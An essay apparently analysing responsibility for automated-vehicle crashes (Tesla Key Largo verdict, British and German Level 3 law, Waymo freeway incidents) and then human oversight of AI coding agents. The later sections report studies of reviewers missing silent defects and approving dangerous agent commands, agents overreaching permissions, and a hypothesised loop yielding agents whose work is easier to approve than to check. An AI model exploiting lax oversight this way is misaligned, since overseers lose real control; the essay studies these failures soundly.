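On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and brought the car to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

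McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 miles per hour a car covers that distance in 11 seconds, so he would have had plenty of time to stop if he had been watching. He also said he had known the car would not stop for signs or lights and that driving safely was his job.

But he had expected it to stop for a parked car. His car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, yet the car neither braked nor sounded a warning. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. Drivers in experiments take longer than that, on average, just to respond to a takeover request.

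Tesla also had a record of how McGee drove. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, or about once every four days. After a lockout, he would often pull over, put the car in park, and set off again with Autopilot back on. On the last trip, it had already locked him out once. Each lockout was a sign to McGee, and to Tesla, that he was supervising badly, but Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system or give him any training.

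Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot also get distracted, that other drivers run the same stop sign, and that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. Nobody had a study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often, and neither side could say how much the design had raised the risk.

Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless sent the main claims to a jury in June 2025, because an injury can legally have several causes. McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely, but that did not make him solely responsible for the crash. The plaintiffs' experts said that Tesla should have monitored drivers better and kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for. As in the 2016 crash, the software let the driver use automatic steering where Tesla's manual did not recommend it, in this case on a two-lane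 rural road.

Tesla also said it had no duty to warn drivers about the danger of not paying attention, because that danger was obvious. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which might not be obvious to a buyer who had heard what the company said about it. She dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla must pay compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation totals $42.6 million, which is Tesla's third of about $129 million in losses. McGee was not a defendant at this trial. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled,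 Fortune (2025) reports.

### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict could still be overturned.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by business groups, asks the court to reverse the judgment. The groups argue that McGee was reckless, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage it from offering any. They also write that McGee "overrode every safety feature", but both sides had agreed before trial that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree. Their claim about other cars is hard to reconcile with the plaintiffs' evidence that General Motors already restricted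 its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. The groups reply that such restrictions were not yet customary and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them.

The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury itself found McGee primarily responsible. This objection is not decisive, because the percentages compare contributions to one crash, while punitive damages punish what the company knew and did. But Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if it showed a disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them over another Autopilot crash because it found no evidence that Tesla knew its system was likely to kill. Bloom thought the evidence in McGee's case was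 stronger, partly because federal investigators had urged Tesla in 2017 to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation is about $128 million, which would bring the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. The cut would not change the division of fault between Tesla and McGee.

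### Tracking and tracing in the two cases

Both cars failed the tracking condition, in different ways. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing where they were not supposed to, so it could not respond properly to the most important reason to brake. The Tesla detected what was in front of it but did not act on it. It put McGee's nearest reason, his foot on the accelerator, ahead of his plan to get home safely and the law requiring him to stop. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, the plan and the law should have come first.

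Calvert and colleagues concluded that nobody met the tracing condition in the Tempe crash. But the condition's original wording requires only that someone was in a position to understand, so the managers who removed the second operator seem to meet it. They could have found out what the software ignored and how operators behaved, and could have known that people would hold them responsible for a death. The case is even clearer for Tesla's managers after the investigators' advice in 2017.

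| | Tempe, 2018 | Key Largo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car respond to the right reasons? | No, it misjudged the pedestrian | No, it detected the hazards but did not act |
| What did the person in the seat understand? | That watching was her job | That driving safely was his job, but he overestimated the car |
| Who at the company could have known enough? | Managers of the test programme | Managers who received the 2017 advice |
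| Whom did the criminal case or the jury hold responsible? | The operator alone | The driver for 67 per cent, Tesla for 33 |

The Florida verdict is closer to the theory's result because the jury recognised that both the driver and the company could have prevented the crash. But the theory does not give percentages, so it cannot be used to judge whether a third was the right share for Tesla.

The difference arises partly because a civil jury can divide responsibility between people, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty of a particular offence. Prosecutors can charge several people, but it is much easier to prove what one operator was looking at than which manager's decision made her inattention deadly. This makes Elish's worry realistic even for an operator who deserved some blame. The Tempe operator could have looked up, but she took all the blame in the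 criminal case for a failure she shared with her employer.

### When the driver is the right person to answer

A supervising driver's duty of care covers only what an ordinary person can do. That includes keeping the phone out of reach, using the system only on roads it is meant for, and stopping when too tired to watch. A driver whom the car keeps locking out of the system for inattention should stop using it. The duty does not include catching every failure that happens without warning, because nobody can do that. A carmaker whose design depends on drivers doing so has to change the design.

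Blame is fair when the driver broke one of these rules knowingly and without a good excuse. Blaming the driver for the harm as well as the risk also requires reason to think that an attentive driver would probably have prevented the harm. McGee's case meets both conditions, given his 11 seconds of clear view, and the Tempe operator's probably does too. The case against the driver in the 2016 crash is weaker because the investigators never established why he was inattentive. The driver's blame in these cases does not reduce the blame the company deserves for ignoring a danger it knew about.

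A driver can fairly have a duty to explain only their own conduct. McGee could say that he had dropped his phone, but not why his car detected the Chevrolet and kept going. Even the plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or they had failed on their own. Only the manufacturer has the software and the full data, so it has to explain what the car did. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had kept the Florida Highway Patrol from getting the crash's Autopilot data. If a company could withhold such data, investigators might have little evidence besides the driver's confession.

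Liability to pay requires the least from the driver. Compulsory insurance can compensate a victim quickly even when the driver did nothing wrong, as with the sudden swerve. The insurer should then be able to recover the manufacturer's share, or owners would pay for defects that only the manufacturer can fix. The victim should not have to wait while the insurer and manufacturer argue. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Benavides Leon, unlike the victims in earlier Autopilot cases, was a third party. She had never agreed to Tesla's terms, so nothing McGee accepted on his touchscreen could reduce what he or Tesla owed her.

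## Who answers when the person in the car is not driving

The supervising drivers in Arizona and Florida had a duty to watch the road. A Level 3 user is allowed to look away, so it makes little sense to blame that person for how the car drives. Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible instead, and when the user becomes responsible again after a takeover request.

### How British law moves responsibility

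Britain has written this switch into law in unusual detail. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of user-in-charge for someone who is in an authorised car, and in a position to control it, while an authorised feature is driving. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives, so prosecutors cannot charge them if, for example, it runs a red light.

According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a user-in-charge must still stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a licence, and be within the limits for alcohol and drugs. They may watch a film on the built-in screen but may not use a phone. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the user has chosen to leave. It also does not protect users who tamper with the car so that the feature works where it is not authorised.

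Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, users become responsible for the driving again when they take control, or when the car has issued a transition demand (the Act's term for a takeover request) and the transition period has run out. The Act requires the government to make rules that give users enough time to prepare and take control, and that make the car keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. It does not set the length of the transition period in seconds.

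Once the period ends, a user who has not touched the wheel loses the immunity. The car must also deal safely with a user who does not respond, and the user stays immune only for an offence that results from its failure to do so.

While the car drives itself, a company called the authorised self-driving entity has general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. The government can suspend the car's authorisation, order the company to correct a fault, or make it compensate road users. Victims do not have to wait for the government to act, because under an earlier British act, from 2018, the insurer pays when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

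No British driver has this immunity yet. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the statement in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects the whole scheme to be in place in the second half of that year. The first working parts of the Act concern taxi and bus services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

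### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed conditional automation since 2017, but whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver, even while the system steers. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system prompts them. They must also take over without undue delay when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended, even without a prompt.

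The car's registered keeper has to compensate victims regardless of fault, normally through compulsory insurance. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The car must record when control passes between driver and system and when it asks the driver to take over, so a court can reconstruct the sequence.

SWOV's *Which judicial and ethical issues are involved in self-driving vehicles?* explains that under Dutch law, drivers of the partly automated cars on sale must keep their hands on the wheel and are always responsible for safety. After a crash, the driver is therefore usually liable, not the developer or manufacturer. The Netherlands would have to change its legislation before drivers could let go of the wheel for long periods, and SWOV reports that the Dutch road authority is examining how to do this.

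### A crash six seconds after the request

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour when it detects unexpected roadworks. It issues a takeover request, which gives the driver ten seconds to take control. The driver is watching a film on the car's display. Six seconds later, before the driver has touched the controls, the car hits and injures a road worker.

| | Great Britain | Germany | Netherlands |
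|---|---|---|---|
| Position before the request | User-in-charge, immune for how the car drives | Driver, but may look away | Driver, responsible throughout |
| When the person must drive | By the end of the transition period | Without undue delay after the request | At all times |
| Position at six seconds | No offence through the car's driving | At fault only if a driver who had stayed ready would have taken over | Usually liable |
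| State of the law in late 2026 | Not yet available for private cars | In force since 2017 | Awaiting new legislation |

In Britain, criminal liability depends on whether the transition period has ended. Here it had not, so the car was still supposed to be driving safely and the authorities would turn to the company. Five seconds later, the period would have ended and the user could be liable. The user could then argue that the car had failed to deal safely with their lack of response. They would need only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

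A German court would have to decide whether six seconds was too long. A 2024 chapter by Calvert and colleagues cites takeover times from 2 to 26 seconds, so a driver who was lawfully watching a film might reasonably need more than six. A driver who had fallen asleep would have a much weaker defence, because the law requires drivers to stay ready to take over. Under Dutch law the takeover request changes very little, since the driver should already have been watching.

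Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that people should not be given responsibilities they are unable to meet. The British deadline satisfies this principle if the government makes it long enough for drivers who react slowly. The German standard can adapt to the circumstances, but drivers may learn only in court whether they were quick enough. The Dutch position gives the driver in this example a responsibility they could meet only by not using the main feature of a Level 3 car.

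As a side effect, the British rule gives a nervous user a reason to wait when stepping in early might save the worker, whereas in Germany waiting can itself be a breach. Suppose a user in Britain grabs the wheel after four seconds and swerves into the next lane without looking. They are now driving, and prosecutors can charge them if the swerve falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. They remain immune only if the car caused the offence and their own careless driving did not contribute to it. A user who does nothing for ten seconds does not run this risk.

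Users who rely on the British immunity must also prove that they were in charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. The evidence for both will probably be in the car's data. The Act lets the government require companies to share data with public authorities and insurers, but a user facing a criminal charge needs that data at least as much as an insurer does.

### Whether naming a company satisfies tracing

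The British company that answers for the injured worker must be of good repute and have the money and competence to meet its obligations. Tracing also requires a person who understands both the car and their own responsibility for it.

One answer is that naming a company only ensures that somebody pays. A company can have a clean record and good insurance without employing anyone who knows how its car behaves at roadworks. Santoni de Sio pointed out in the white paper that strict liability, which does not depend on fault, always compensates victims. Fault liability is fairer to the people involved, but it can leave victims unpaid when nobody could have predicted the malfunction. A law can therefore ensure that every victim is paid without establishing who understood the car's behaviour.

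The Act's penalties for people inside the company support this answer, because they apply to safety information that the company falsifies or withholds from the government. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the information would have revealed an increased risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. A company that honestly reports a poor design commits neither offence. Senior managers share the company's guilt only if they consented to the offence or connived in it, so a manager who never learned of the problem is not guilty.

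The Act also gives officials a way to find a responsible person. The government can require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it provides. The nominee must consent, so they should know about the role. If the company commits an information offence, the nominee commits it too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. Not knowing is no excuse, so the nominee has a strong motive to find out how the car behaves.

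The Department for Transport also suggests that companies could prove their competence with a safety management system that defines each person's responsibilities and the skills they need. Officials can then question those people, because the Act allows them to demand that a company produce a particular employee for interview, even one with no other connection to the United Kingdom. These interviews could provide evidence about tracing that driving data cannot.

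The second answer depends on how the government uses its powers. The government can choose whether to require a nominee, who is responsible for information but not for the car's design. A stricter scheme would require the company to name whoever approved the car's behaviour at roadworks. Before authorising the car, officials could ask that person what the car does when a worker steps over the cones. If nobody at the company can answer, the company may be able to pay for the worker's injuries, but it does not meet the tracing condition.

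### Three jobs in the control room

Removing the driver ends the problem of takeover requests, but people are still involved. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that driverless taxis have "a lot of human components behind the scenes". Remote staff can do one of three different jobs.

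In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car over a radio link. That person is the driver, but has to cope with a delay. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 3.5 metres during a quarter-second delay. Germany has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

In remote supervision, the car drives while a person watches it continuously and steps in when it errs. That person does a Level 2 driver's job from an office, as the white paper proposed for pods. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", so a pod that depended on a constant watcher would fail the Act's self-driving test.

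In remote assistance, the car drives itself but requests advice from a person when its software cannot resolve a situation. It might send pictures of a blocked street with a query about whether the lane is closed, then carry out the manoeuvre once the adviser answers. Waymo says its remote staff work this way. Germany's 2021 rules for driverless cars similarly require a human "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off but need not watch all the time.

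The three jobs carry different responsibilities. A remote driver can answer for a collision much as an ordinary driver would. An adviser can fairly answer only for the advice, given what the car showed them, and not for the car's failure to request help. British law fills that gap by providing for licensed operators, companies with general responsibility for detecting problems during a driverless journey and responding to them.

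### Whether trained staff do better than drivers

Santoni de Sio hoped that trained control-room staff would not face the pressures that drivers face on the road, but experience with other remotely operated vehicles is discouraging. Calvert and colleagues cite studies that found unmanned aircraft had about 100 times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft. The main cause was poorly designed controls and displays, so training alone would not have solved the problem.

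They also describe a review in which researchers considered how 100 shipping accidents would have gone if the ships had been autonomous. Groundings would have been less likely, but the consequences of a grounding or a fire would probably have been worse with nobody on board to deal with them. A driverless taxi has passengers on board, but they have no training and no controls.

Remote assistants respond to requests for guidance, so they avoid the long, dull watch that wears down supervising drivers, but many cars can need guidance at once. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. This is about one for every 43 cars, far too few to watch them all.

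Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars ask:

staff busy = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

Suppose each of the 3,000 cars sends two requests for help an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 50 of the 70 assistants are then busy. If something makes every car send four requests an hour, keeping up takes 100 assistants. The cars then send 12,000 requests an hour, but 70 assistants can answer only 8,400. After an hour, 3,600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 26 minutes for an assistant.

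The request rates are invented, but Waymo faced this problem in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars treated the dark lights as four-way stops and sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said afterwards that a spike in these requests had created a backlog, and that slow answers had added to the congestion. An operator that staffs for the average hour will have too few people in an emergency, when the police and fire brigade also need the streets clear.

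Santoni de Sio's hope is therefore most realistic where a car can safely wait for an answer, such as on a quiet street, where a stationary taxi is a nuisance. A taxi that stops on a freeway is a hazard, so the adviser comes under the time pressure that the control room was supposed to remove.

### Waymo and the highway patrol

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding on Highway 101 when his car drove through the cones into a construction zone and sped up. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Slade said that a highway patrol car gave chase, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo." Records list seven such cases in the Bay Area on one day that month. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars, and began gradually restoring the rides in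 late July.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of the same highway near Burlingame. The next day, officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, holding traffic behind their patrol cars while debris was cleared ahead. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a driverless Waymo that edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car moved back into the stopped lane.

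On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

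At the traffic break, the car failed to track the officers' reasons. The officers wanted every vehicle to wait so that the road ahead could be made safe, and they had the legal authority to require it. The passenger's plan to arrive on time was a reason for the car to continue, but under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, a more distant reason, such as the duty to obey the police, takes priority over a plan.

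Police officers are hard to place on the proximity scale. An officer's order concerns what one car should do now, so it ranks as close as a driver's wish to brake, but its authority comes from the state. A designer who included police orders in the software only as a general norm could fail to account for an officer in the road who is giving one.

The car's eventual stop is weak evidence of tracking, because it stopped after the officers had blocked the way and might have done the same for a fallen tree. To find out whether the car responded to the order, a tester would have to leave the gap open and see whether it stayed where it was.

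### Who could answer for it

The passenger cannot be held responsible for how the car drove, because they had no part in driving it. A remote adviser might be responsible if the car requested help and the adviser gave bad advice. If the car sent no request, even the best-trained remote staff could not have corrected it in time. Remote assistance has the same weakness as a takeover request, because both depend on the car detecting its own problem.

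Waymo's managers are better candidates. Ten years earlier, Santoni de Sio's white paper had reported Mary Cummings's warning to the US Senate that autonomous cars could not follow a policeman's directions. The cars have improved greatly since, but the managers also had the incidents of May and their own June recall report, which described cars entering closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. When they resumed the service, they were in a position to understand the risk and to know that people would hold them responsible for it.

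Under the original wording, that is enough to satisfy tracing for the construction zones. The traffic break is less clear, since a car that misreads cones will not necessarily misread a patrol car. The regulator also shares some responsibility, because it knew about the problems in May and the fixes that followed did not prevent more cars from entering closed zones.

### A good safety record with a gap in it

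Waymo's crash record is much better than that of human drivers. Sataua reports the company's own figures, which cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion from older data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that in about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police.

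Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, or 68 per cent fewer. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had driven relatively little there.

In July 2026, before the freeway order, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, argued that regulators should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. This is a good argument against banning Waymo from city streets, where it was still giving more than half a million rides a week in November. It is weaker against the freeway order because the IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo offered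 freeway trips to passengers in California. Reimer adds that the company keeps changing its software, so data from old miles may be of little use in judging today's car.

Crash figures also leave out failures that hurt nobody. Suppose a car wrongly enters one closure in 1,000, and a worker is in its path in one of every 100 of those entries. The car would threaten a worker once in 100,000 closures, so it could have an excellent crash record while road crews' safety depended on luck. A regulator would need to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they wrongly entered.

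The three cars at Burlingame very probably made the same mistake because they ran the same software. If each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of entering the closure, the probability that three given cars would all do so would be one in a billion. Unlike a human driver's lapse, which usually affects only that driver's car, a fault in Waymo's software can send one car after another into the same road crew until somebody changes the software or stops the service.

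The order therefore fits the evidence fairly well, because it took the cars off the roads where they had repeatedly failed and left them on the streets where their record is strong. Before the cars return to those roads, the Department of Motor Vehicles wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways, but for now its cars there again have specialists behind the wheel as supervising drivers.

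## What driving shows about human oversight of general AI systems

Many office workers now supervise machines too. Software developers give tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files and running commands. The developers approve each action or review the finished work. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in the US public sector.

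Some researchers have compared overseeing software with older kinds of supervision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their four properties of meaningful human control using two cases, an automated car and a hiring system that scores applicants from recorded video interviews. In the hiring case, the employer sets a pass mark and the software lists the applicants who meet it, but nobody receives an explanation of the scores. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents. Neither group tested drivers alongside people who oversee software, so it is an inference that findings about drivers also apply to these overseers.

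### Errors that come without warning

Drivers find it hard to keep watching for rare errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice unannounced errors in software. Thirty-six people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a check in two others, and passed the check despite a silent defect in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

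Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The experiment suggests that reviewers' alertness wears off quickly. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Because a third of the tasks had a silent defect, the experiment can't show how months without an error affect a reviewer.

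A much larger test used rarer errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for permission before running commands, and once in each session the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

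Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Even if people refused dangerous commands three times as often when their own files were at risk, they would still approve about six in ten. The study does not show why refusals fell. Testers may have stopped reading the commands, or they may have read them and assumed from experience that they were harmless, as a driver assumes the car has detected the lorry.

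### Coming to the work late

Someone who first looks at an agent's work when it is finished has missed what led up to it, just as a driver looking up from a phone has missed what happened on the road. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the agent's plans, tools and intermediate results are long and scattered, and that parts may disappear. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do.

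Understanding the work takes time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent 62 per cent of that time without typing when they caught the defect and 43 per cent when they missed it. Gaze did not reliably predict whether someone would find the defect. An employer who measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could therefore make the same mistake as a carmaker that measures attention by force on the steering wheel.

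People seem to engage more when the agent consults them before it starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Many rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often users catch errors. It does show that the same people who approve nearly every command will disagree with the agent about goals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope of a task before they begin.

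However, setting rules in advance can backfire. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case approved 40 per cent of the requests in which an agent overreached, while those who had first written their own policy for the agent approved 67 per cent. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't establish the reason. Perhaps people who had written a policy felt that it was already protecting them.

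### Better agents and less careful reviewers

Drivers tend to watch a car less closely the more reliable it is. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described the same change with AI: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

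Experience delegating to AI does not seem to make people better at checking its work. In the experiment, people who often gave AI multi-step tasks caught no more silent defects than others. Programming skill did help. Beginners caught 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If agents do the programming, people get less practice in the skill that helps them catch defects.

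Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that has no close parallel in the evidence on drivers. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents whose work is easier to approve and harder to check. The researchers present this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it.

Users of coding agents do intervene. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions, found that people interrupted the agent 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of the time and asked for corrections after about 46 per cent of prompts. But they did so about as often when they left all the coding to the agent as when they shared it. Code written entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people shared the work. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the comparison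 suggests that users who object often are not necessarily checking the code closely.

### When people check less and nothing visibly breaks

A more reliable car can be safer even though its driver supervises it less well, and something similar may have happened at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Ten months after that goal was set, output per developer had about doubled.

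| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, but the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is evidence against the fear that quality collapses as soon as people check less. Either the new code was about as good as the old, or automated review caught enough of the problems in code that people no longer checked.

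The researchers warn that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Their measures also cover only a short period, and a silent defect may stay hidden for longer. So far, the finding therefore concerns safety more than control. It doesn't show who could explain and answer for the third of changes that no person reviewed.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a wider dispute between people who see human review as a bottleneck and people who want humans accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The theory of meaningful human control does not rule this out, since it allows control at a distance, but someone at such a company would have to understand what the automated review misses and accept responsibility for it.

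A company that relies on people to catch what its automated check misses may also gain little protection. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent.

### What Article 14 requires

European law nevertheless gives human overseers a central role. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to do what the left column lists, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The comparisons with driving are not part of the law.

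| What the overseer must be able to do | Nearest equivalent in a car |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Know the operational design domain and watch the road |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | Know that attention fades |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know what the car is about to do |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Switch the system off or take the wheel |
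| Stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Start a minimum risk manoeuvre |

The second requirement is the weakest because it only requires that people can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A warning did not help Mackworth's participants, and the programmers who missed silent defects knew the check was incomplete. Article 14's general requirement for effective oversight is stronger. A regulator could read it as requiring evidence that typical overseers catch errors, though the article does not prescribe a test for this.

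When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or bodies, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. Two people who are both poor at the task would still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6 per cent of errors, together they would catch about 25 per cent if their misses were independent, and less if they tended to miss the same ones.

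None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law came into force six days before that date. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The European Commission says the delay will help ensure that technical standards are ready first.

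### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. It finds that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

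The blame then moves to front-line staff, as in Green's example of facial recognition in Detroit. These officials become the moral crumple zone, as drivers do in automated driving. Green has also said that overseers often have many cases and "are on a tight schedule" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then review the case. Calvert and Zgonnikov's proposal to approve car and driver together similarly puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the system.

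One reply is that employers can improve oversight. Mitchell and colleagues build on Green's work but want to support overseers with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They would also give the job of approving to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. A software company can do this by giving the decision to someone without a deadline to meet, but a driver can't, because the person supervising the car also wants to get home.

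Another reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to follow as they happen. There is some evidence that people adapt. In the experiment with silent defects, participants caught 28 per cent of the defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. But their confidence became no better at predicting whether they were right, and most reviewers never receive such prompt feedback.

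A weak overseer may also be better than none, since refusing 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands still prevents some damage. Green's objection is strongest when an agency uses the overseer's presence to justify adopting a system it would otherwise have rejected, because the small benefit of oversight then comes with a much larger risk.

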